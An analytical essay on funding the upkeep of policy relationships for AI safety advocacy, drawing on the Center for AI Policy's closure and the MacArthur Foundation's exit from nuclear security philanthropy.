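A funder who expects access to become scarcer has a reason to spend soon on either upkeep or building, since both would give the group a tie before new ones get more expensive. The funder should still choose between the two by comparing their costs today. Maintaining a tie may get more expensive too, since an old contact who hears from forty newcomers has less time for everyone.

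If building relationships will become cheaper, the funder has a reason to delay both upkeep and new building, provided there is still time before a policy window opens. Building could become cheaper for some kinds of relationship and more expensive for others. New funding can quickly pay for events, travel and a second adviser, but it can't quickly produce a relationship that rests on five years of giving a staffer honest answers.

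Growth could also make an existing tie more useful. An adviser whom a committee counsel already trusts can introduce three new colleagues and vouch for them. That raises G for the original tie and makes the next three easier to build. A funder who expects the field to grow might therefore pay extra to maintain the ties of the few people who can and will make introductions.

### If powerful AI is near

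People who expect AI to match or exceed human experts within a few years often take that timeline as a reason to spend heavily on relationships now. gabsherm argues that campaigners on most other issues can lose and try again over several election cycles while the risk stays about the same, but that AI advocates may get only a handful of policy windows in the next few years.

This belief changes two inputs. Policy windows may open more often as AI causes more incidents and attracts more attention, which would raise λ. There may also be a deadline, after which governments will have made the decisions that matter and the tie will be worth nothing. The table shows the most a group should pay each year to maintain the $2 million tie under different assumptions about λ and the deadline.

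| Average time between windows | No deadline | Three-year deadline | One-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | $83,000 | $52,000 | $22,000 |
| Two years | $118,000 | $91,000 | $42,000 |
| One year | $148,000 | $137,000 | $77,000 |

A deadline alone makes upkeep less valuable, because slower decay takes time to make a difference. If nothing after next summer counts, upkeep adds nothing to a tie that would have lasted until then anyway. More frequent windows make upkeep more valuable. With a three-year deadline and a window every two years, the ceiling is slightly higher than in the original example.

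For a major contact, even $22,000 is far more than upkeep costs. The deadline matters more for minor contacts. If a tie would be worth $100,000 in a window, and windows open every four years, the ceiling on upkeep is about $2,600 a year with a three-year deadline and $1,100 with a one-year deadline. Upkeep that costs $2,000 a year is therefore worthwhile only with the three-year deadline. As a deadline gets closer, a group should shorten its list of contacts and concentrate on using the ties it has.

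Short timelines usually make building new ties less worthwhile. In the original example, a tie that takes a year to build loses 26% of its value because of the wait. With a three-year deadline, it loses 38%. If there is no deadline but windows open once a year on average, it loses 65%, because the next window will probably come before the tie is ready. In that last case, building a tie for $15,000 is equivalent to paying $43,000 for one that works immediately.

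So someone who thinks powerful AI is near has good reason to maintain important ties rather than build similar ones from scratch, but less reason to maintain every tie. Someone who expects powerful AI soon but thinks governments will ignore it until it is too late should put less effort into both maintaining and building ties, since λ would be close to zero.

### The case for positioning before a crisis

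Many people in AI governance expect the most important policy window to follow a disaster, whereas the inputs above are based on windows arriving at random. One contributor to the discussion of the essay *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* describes a "wait for a crisis" strategy of drafting legislation, talking to people about it, and being ready when Congress wants to act.

gabsherm argues for something like this. In the essay's account, the content of crisis legislation depends almost entirely on proposals that someone has already written, relationships that already exist and people whom officials already trust. Advocates should therefore get to know legislative staff over several years, and keep their proposals short enough to start a negotiation. They should also circulate those proposals early, so that staff remember them when the problem becomes urgent.

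The essay gives three American examples. After the 2008 financial collapse, Congress took days to pass the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a $700 billion bank rescue based largely on a short Treasury proposal. After the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, a law on reporting cyber incidents drew on more than 80 recommendations that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had published nine months earlier. Surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

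Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about international agreements in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for Chatham House, a British policy institute. They find that crises speed up the use of existing institutions and procedures but rarely create new ones. After the 2008 crash, governments worked mainly through central banks, finance ministries and the G20. Countries with little say in those negotiations ended up with rules that others had written.

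Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments draft agreements in advance and set up back-channels and networks of technical experts. They point to an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States led in drafting a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons years before countries were ready to accept it, and they agreed on it fairly quickly in 2016. A draft about AI would need to be rewritten more often.

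The WannaCry ransomware attack is weaker evidence for upkeep. When it hit more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response effectively, though it had opened only the previous autumn. Its technical credibility apparently made up for its short history. However, the centre had absorbed staff from older agencies, who probably brought their contacts with them.

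COVID-19 is a more serious problem for the argument. The World Health Organization had existed for over seventy years and had a procedure for declaring emergencies and links to every health ministry. It used both, yet the pandemic produced few lasting international arrangements. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the organisation's weak powers, disputes over the origin of the virus, and governments putting their own vaccine supplies first. Under the rule for upkeep, the channels were working when the window opened, but G was small.

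Another objection to gabsherm's examples, which the essay acknowledges, is that all three laws came from relationships inside government. In the case of the bank rescue, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told his staff in February 2008 to explore options with their colleagues at the Federal Reserve, according to a draft history published by Brookings (2018). They summarised these in a memo that became known as the "Break the Glass" plan. Salon's *The $700 billion bailout inside story* (2009) cites an account by Phillip Swagel, a senior Treasury official at the time, who wrote that the department had begun assembling the elements of the rescue by March.

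These officials were already responsible for responding to a crisis. But *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel, 2009) reports that they couldn't act on their plan for months because Treasury lacked the legal authority and Congress was reluctant to grant it. An outside group with an equally good memo and a few friendly staffers would have been in a much weaker position.

The Solarium Commission was also an official body, created by Congress and with sitting legislators among its members. The law that drew on its work passed in 2022, more than a year after the hack became public. A newcomer would have had time to build some relationships in between, so the example is weaker support for upkeep than it first appears.

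Preparing may still be worth the money for outside groups, but a funder can't estimate G for an outsider from these examples. A better test would be to compare outside groups that had similar proposals before a crisis, some with good contacts and some without, and see whose wording reached the final law. gabsherm presents the case for early positioning as a hypothesis to test, and says that very little research exists on how outside advocates influence policy at such moments, even in other fields.

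For now, the examples suggest that outsiders should try to get their ideas into officials' own plans. An adviser who helped a ministry write its emergency plan wouldn't need to reach a minister during a crisis, because the ministry would already have the advice in writing. The adviser would still need someone there to remember the reasons behind it.

In AI policy, many such plans have yet to be written. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating the response to an AI incident, and that countries have no standard way to report one to each other.

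Crisis exercises are one way for outsiders to help. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a simulated wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a government-backed AI model. Partway through, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the officials lost the leverage they had relied on.

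An exercise like this gives officials a reason to attend in a quiet year, and it introduces them to one another as well as to the organisers. It would take little effort to ask the participants a year later whether any of them had called each other since.

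## How funders have treated upkeep in practice

The rules for choosing between maintaining relationships and building new ones require numbers that foundations seldom have, such as how fast a group's relationships decay. In practice, grantmakers read an application, ask people they trust about the group, and decide. A group that spends much of its time on upkeep has several disadvantages in that process.

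### Why grant reviews miss upkeep

A research group can show its funder the papers it published that year, but an adviser who spent the year keeping up with 60 officials has only the same 60 names to show as the year before, or fewer if some officials left after an election. The best evidence that officials value the adviser is usually private, because a staffer who takes advice on a draft bill rarely wants the adviser to publicize it.

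The benefits of upkeep also come mainly when a policy window opens. If windows open at random, once every four years on average, a two-year grant has a 61% chance of ending before the next one, however good the group is.

The political scientist Steven Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt argued in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) that funders should evaluate advocates over long periods instead of judging single campaigns. Political results have many causes, and a well-run campaign can fail for reasons its organisers couldn't have changed. They therefore wanted funders to look at whether an organisation adapts when circumstances change, and at its reputation among people who work on the same issues. They thought this took trained judgement more than measurement.

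A rough calculation supports them by showing how slowly a funder who waits for results will learn whether a group is good. Suppose a good group wins one campaign in five, a poor group wins one in ten, and the funder initially thinks a group is equally likely to be either. After one defeat, the funder should put the chance that the group is good at 47%. After ten defeats in a row, which could easily take 15 years, the chance is still 24%.

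Reputation is quicker to look up, but hard to check from outside. A grantmaker in California who wants to know what Washington thinks of a group will probably ask other advocates, who may be the group's friends or its rivals for the same grants. They may have picked up their opinions from one another, much as Burt's bankers apparently did, so ten people who give the same verdict may be repeating one person's experience. The staffers who have worked with the group know most, but they have little reason to speak frankly to a foundation.

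### An organisation built for the next window

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) depended on funders making this kind of judgement. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, and aimed to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and allowed a small government office to block a system's release if its audit was inadequate.

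In a May 2025 fundraising appeal, Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), wrote that Congress might do nothing about AI for years, however good the advocacy. CAIP wanted staffers to find its proposals familiar and serious, so that they would turn to CAIP once a disaster or public pressure made Congress act. Green-Lowe thought AI safety advocates had wasted an opportunity in spring 2023 because they had neither a concrete bill nor a network of contacts. CAIP had made the same case in a late 2024 funding pitch, *Support CAIP’s Advocacy Work in 2025*, warning that the next AI crisis could come at any time.

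In just under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff. According to Green-Lowe, it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate for half an hour about once a quarter. Even if all 406 meetings had taken place in the second year, that schedule would have covered only about 100 people. CAIP had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

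Some of these relationships appear to have been useful to both sides. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft AI bills, although Green-Lowe couldn't name them without breaching Washington etiquette. None of the three bills passed, which he attributed to an unusually unproductive Congress. Three offices quoted CAIP's endorsements in press releases. In 2025 several offices invited CAIP to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it sent them 15 proposals.

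### What each meeting cost

CAIP never published a cost per meeting, but its finances allow a rough estimate. Impala, which compiles data on non-profits, lists CAIP's spending as $301,500 in what was evidently its first fiscal year. By May 2025 CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep its team of ten. It had reached that size only in January, so its second year probably cost no more than $1.6 million. The two years would then have cost at most about $1.9 million, or $4,700 for each of the 406 meetings.

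The lower estimate, about $1,300 per meeting, is based on the $531,720 in lobbying spending that CAIP disclosed from the start of 2024 to mid-2025, according to Legis1. That spending excludes much of the organisation's work. The earlier guess of $3,750 for ControlAI's British meetings falls between this and the higher estimate.

The higher figure counts the cost of everything CAIP produced, including 20 events, 14 research papers and 122 blog posts, as a cost of its meetings. But Green-Lowe argued that the lobbyists needed much of this support, and he saw no sensible way to cut the team. Congressional offices kept asking which part of the public CAIP represented and what other groups thought of its ideas, and CAIP lost credibility when nobody on the staff was responsible for finding out.

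If he was right, the earlier budget of $1,883 a year for each contact is too low for a group that has to operate on its own. At CAIP's full size, 100 regular contacts would have cost $16,000 each. That figure overstates the cost of upkeep because it also covers writing legislation and recruiting student groups. Still, one adviser can probably maintain contacts cheaply only if others at the same organisation or allied ones do the work that makes the adviser worth meeting.

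### How the money ran out

In 2024, donors were writing the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls. Green-Lowe estimated that it took him 80 hours to recruit an employee and about one hour to raise the money for that person's annual salary. He hired as fast as he could find suitable people. In 2025, CAIP's funding fell by more than half, and by May CAIP had about $150,000 in cash, just over a month's spending. It stopped most of its work in June and laid off most of its staff.

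CAIP was partly to blame. It seems to have hired too quickly, which put people in jobs that didn't suit them and left it short of technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. One former employee set out to show that funders were broadly hostile to advocacy, but after talking to people who knew the funders, he concluded that CAIP's own mistakes mattered more than he had thought. Other AI advocacy groups that started around the same time have had no obvious trouble raising money.

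Funders also set an unusually high bar for groups like CAIP. As a 501(c)(4), CAIP could lobby much more than an ordinary US charity, but its donors couldn't deduct their gifts from their taxes. Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, told CAIP that this made money for such groups scarce. It respected CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, said CAIP was doing good work but that it knew of more promising AI policy projects than its donors could fund.

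One reason for the high bar is a worry about crowding, since a staffer who has just met one AI safety group may not make time for another. Green-Lowe has estimated that a typical staffer who covers many subjects has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. CAIP's quarterly meetings took two hours a year, so its regular contacts must have had much more time for the subject. Crowding seems a smaller problem with them than with a staffer new to AI, for whom one poor meeting could use up a year's attention. But a good meeting may make that staffer more willing to see the next group.

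Funders also fear that advocacy will backfire. A clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into one party's cause, as happened with climate change, or help to pass a bad law. Green-Lowe chose to work on Congress partly because it rarely repeals its laws, but that would also make a bad law hard to undo. CAIP tried to limit the political risk by courting offices in both parties. Donors may also have worried about themselves, since critics had used press coverage to attack AI safety groups through their funders.

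Both explanations are probably partly true. Funders could reasonably doubt that CAIP was the right organisation to maintain these relationships, but that didn't make the relationships worthless.

### What happened to the contacts

The Center for AI Policy survives as a small operation. Its executive director still gives congressional offices free, confidential comments on draft legislation, with help from volunteer experts, and its network of student advocates continues. The center says many of its main staff would gladly return if it found money. One departing employee compiled internal documents for any successor. Restarting full operations would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

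It is much less clear how many of CAIP's contacts passed to other groups. Congress's interest in AI safety revived about 15 months after CAIP closed. At the House's average rate of staff turnover, 77% of the House staffers CAIP knew would still have been in the same offices by then. The bigger loss was on CAIP's side, because most of the people those staffers knew at CAIP had been out of the job for over a year.

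All three serious bills before Congress this December would let the government block dangerous AI models, a power that was central to CAIP's model bill. Other groups had the same idea, and nobody has shown that CAIP's meetings influenced these bills. A funder who wanted to find out could ask the staffers who drafted the bills where the wording came from.

### Would written criteria have helped?

None of the funders who turned CAIP down gave Green-Lowe specific criticisms of its work, and several said only that they preferred other projects. He now wants AI safety funders to publish formal criteria before they invite applications. Each criterion would be worth points, and applicants would see their scores. Grantmakers could still overrule the total if they explained why in writing.

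He had used this method for five years to review grants for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. For instance, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He estimates that Open Philanthropy could develop criteria for its AI governance grants for about $600,000 a year, roughly half a percent of what it gives in that field. He also thinks that the informal approach favours research, because grantmaking teams employ about four people with research backgrounds for every one with political advocacy experience.

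One grantmaker objected that groups would game the criteria, for example by booking hundreds of meetings with junior staff who had no influence. Green-Lowe responds that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. But a funder can't confirm that an unnamed office accepted a confidential edit as easily as an inspector can count apartments. A simple points system might have given CAIP a very high score for its 406 meetings and no points for the edits, even though the edits were better evidence that staffers trusted it.

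So a quality score would bring back the judgement of reputation that Teles and Schmitt recommend, but as a number. Written criteria could still improve that judgement by listing existing relationships as something the funder values, specifying whose opinions it will seek, and committing it to judge the group over several years. Green-Lowe says that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have refused the job or refocused CAIP's work.

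### MacArthur judged a campaign and left a field

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation began supporting work on nuclear security in the 1980s. From 2014 to 2020 it gave about $15 million a year, nearly a third of the $47 million that private donors gave the whole field, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). Some of the organisations it supported had few other major funders.

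In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation began concentrating its giving on a few "big bets", each with a time limit and a midpoint review. The nuclear bet aimed for broad agreement among countries as a step toward a negotiated deal by 2030 on materials that can be used in weapons. At the end of 2020 the foundation decided to end all its nuclear funding. It explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that it saw no "line of sight" to the bet's goals within the time available.

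MacArthur Foundation staff had asked the consultancy ORS Impact whether the strategy was making progress towards its own goals by its own deadline, and the board used the answer as one of several inputs to this decision. The evaluation did not assess the nuclear field as a whole, yet MacArthur ended its general support for expert organisations along with the campaign for an agreement.

Teles and Schmitt had warned against this sort of reasoning. The campaign's timing was unlucky, since President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Even if MacArthur was right that the campaign would fail, the experts it paid might still be useful in the 2030s.

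Turnover inside the foundation probably contributed too. MacArthur had a new president, and its lead nuclear programme officer had left for another foundation, so by mid-2020 nobody there was championing the subject. Advocates can lose a funder through staff turnover, just as they can lose contacts in government.

### The danger rose as the money fell

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, about 14 months after MacArthur's decision. The foundation didn't reverse that decision, but it had already planned a gradual exit. It spent about $30 million on a final three-year programme, including $12.8 million in flexible grants to ten of the field's main organisations.

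ORS Impact's evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024 to see how this had gone. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that all ten organisations had tried to replace MacArthur's money and nearly half had found at least some. Most still worried about whether they could carry on as before, and a couple thought they or the field were in crisis. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that grantees thought nuclear security was having the hardest time of the fields MacArthur planned to leave.

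Toma, who had worked in philanthropy for more than 15 years, predicted in June 2022 that the exit would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The later evidence for this is thin. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Nobody seems to have counted how many experts left, or compared that number with the losses in an ordinary year.

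The total funding gap was also smaller than MacArthur's size suggests. Longview had announced it expected to give about $10 million a year, so Toma estimated that private funding would drop by only about $5 million, to $42 million. That total doesn't show whether existing relationships survived. If a new funder supports different organisations, the field's budget can hold steady while an expert with 20 years of contacts loses their job.

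Greater danger did not create a good opportunity for agreements either. The evaluators found more interest in discussing nuclear deterrence, but opinions had polarised and the US was moving from arms control towards building up its arsenal. We therefore can't tell from MacArthur's exit how many agreements the lost expertise would have produced. But the invasion shows that a subject can become urgent again soon after a funder has given up on it.

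MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation should plan the end of a programme from the start and tell grantees clearly what will happen. The Hewlett Foundation had earlier run its own time-limited nuclear programme, which made its last grants in 2014. That programme had also started without an exit date, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

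### Five ways to pay for upkeep

A multi-year core grant pays for an organisation as a whole and lets it decide how to spend the money. A retainer pays for a small part of someone's time. Funders can also pay for shared contact records or for handovers when people leave, or they can hold money back until a policy window opens. The costs below are rough and come from CAIP's budget or the earlier example of one adviser with 60 contacts.

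| Tool | Example cost | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year core grant | $1.6 million a year for a team like CAIP's | The whole team and its ability to plan | Pays for much besides relationships |
| Retainer | $75,500 a year for 60 contacts at half the usual frequency | One adviser's familiarity with officials | Fails if the adviser resigns |
| Shared contact record | About $5,000 a year for an hour's work a week | Names, job changes and past promises | Can't transfer trust, and could leak |
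| Funded handover | About $27,000 for a month of two lobbyists' time | Introductions to a successor | Needs a successor that officials will accept |
| Reserve | $900,000 for six months of a team like CAIP's | The ability to grow quickly | Can't quickly rebuild lapsed ties |

The nuclear exit provides some evidence on multi-year, unrestricted grants. Grantees called them invaluable, and the evaluators rated the support for the ten main organisations as the most successful part of the final programme. But grantees will nearly always praise unconditional money. The rating also reflected how well they were replacing MacArthur's money and whether they stayed on good terms with MacArthur, so it is weak evidence about their contacts with officials. There was no similar group of organisations with short, restricted grants to compare them with.

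Toma argues more generally for large, flexible, multi-year grants, saying that organisations without them struggle to attract talented people, take risks or think strategically. CAIP's experience supports the point about staff. By May 2025 Green-Lowe was encouraging his employees to look for other jobs, because he could promise them only a few more weeks of pay.

Retainers and reserves work best together. Suppose a funder had kept three of CAIP's ten staff for 15 months from June 2025, until Congress became interested again, then paid for six months at full size. At an average of $160,000 per person a year, that would have cost $600,000 plus $900,000, or $1.5 million. Keeping all ten for the same 21 months would have cost $2.8 million.

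The cheaper plan has risks. Green-Lowe would say that three people can't keep a group credible in Washington, so the three might have to work inside another organisation. The plan also assumes that the other seven could come back quickly. If none did, recruiting replacements at 80 hours each would take 560 hours, or 14 weeks of one person's time, just as Congress was getting busy.

A reserve needs clear conditions for its release, such as a committee scheduling a vote on a frontier AI bill, or the money could arrive late. A bill can change a great deal in four months, but in May 2025 CAIP expected one funder to announce its decisions in June and another to pay out only in September or October.

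A related argument is for *patient philanthropy*, in which donors invest their money until they find an unusually good time to spend it. The Patient Philanthropy Fund helped pay for Toma's report, which concluded that such a time had come for nuclear security. Waiting works badly for relationships unless someone maintains them in the meantime.

Handovers look like the best value, particularly when a funder has decided to let a group close. Two CAIP lobbyists could have spent their last month introducing their contacts to other groups, at a cost of about $27,000. If that had saved 30 of 100 regular contacts, each would have cost about $900, compared with perhaps $20,000 to build a similar relationship. Thirty is a guess, but saving even two would have justified the expense.

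Shared records are also cheap, but they can expose private remarks. A staffer who tells one adviser that the committee chair is wavering hasn't agreed to let six allied groups read about it. Allies could safely share who knows whom and who has changed jobs, and leave private remarks out.

### Signs that a relationship is alive

A funder who pays for upkeep needs a way to tell whether it's working. Unprompted requests from officials are probably the best sign, since officials have little reason to ask for advice they don't want. Green-Lowe made this argument, pointing out that senior staff and committee lawyers routinely contacted CAIP for its opinions. He distinguished these requests from the polite meeting with a junior staffer that almost any advocacy group can get.

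Groups that know how a funder will judge them can manipulate any of these signs.

| Sign | How a group could game it | What the funder could check |
|---|---|---|
| Officials ask for help unprompted | Get a friendly staffer to send a question | Who asked, and whether they work on the subject |
| Offices accept edits to a bill | Suggest changes the office wanted anyway | Whether the edits advance the group's stated aims |
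| More senior staff attend meetings | Count people who looked in for five minutes | Whether they asked for anything afterwards |
| Offices quote the group's support | Endorse every bill on offer | Which bills the group declined to endorse |
| A departing contact introduces a successor | Count an exchange of polite emails | Whether the successor met the adviser again |
| Old contacts answer a small request | Write only to the friendliest | Draw the names at random |

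The signs can also be misleading when nobody is cheating. A relationship that would work well in a crisis may produce no requests in a quiet year, and an adviser who flatters officials may get plenty. So a funder should look at several signs over two or three years, and give particular weight to times when an official heard unwelcome advice and called again.

Much of this evidence is confidential, and a group that gives its funder a list of private requests may lose the trust it is trying to prove. A former congressional staffer with no stake in the grant could review a sample, speak to a few contacts who agree, and give the funder only a general assessment. Green-Lowe estimates that a professional analyst could write criteria and run a grant round in about three months for around $50,000. That is too much for a $75,500 retainer, but small compared with a three-year grant to a team like CAIP's.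 Several funders could also share the cost.

### Keeping the wrong organisations alive

Upkeep funding can preserve organisations that ought to close. Toma describes funders who, out of inertia, pride or friendship with the experts who work there, keep a favourite grantee on "philanthropic life-support" for years, with enough money to survive but too little to do its job well. Funders can conveniently justify such a grant as "maintaining relationships", because an organisation that has stopped achieving anything looks much like one that is waiting for a policy window.

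The nuclear field shows how this can happen across many organisations. The MacArthur Foundation's evaluators found that the same people had led the field for decades, that newcomers struggled to establish themselves, and that the field hadn't built public support for its policies. In its final programme, MacArthur gave the ten main organisations an average of $1.3 million each, and gave thirteen grantees that were bringing new people into the field about $420,000 each. Some of those newcomers left when money ran short, while the established organisations had the reputation and contacts to look for other donors.

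MacArthur's grants may not have caused this. The established organisations were larger, and letting them collapse would hardly have helped young analysts who wanted to work there. But a funder that protects existing relationships for long enough may have few new ideas to bring to officials, even if its access to them is excellent.

A funder can lower this risk by asking which relationships would be lost if an organisation closed, and whether another group could take them over. If an ageing organisation has one adviser whom officials still call, the funder could offer to pay that adviser's salary elsewhere. Toma has closed an organisation herself and knows it's hard. A director should find it easier to agree to close if the staff have jobs to go to and their contacts have someone to call.
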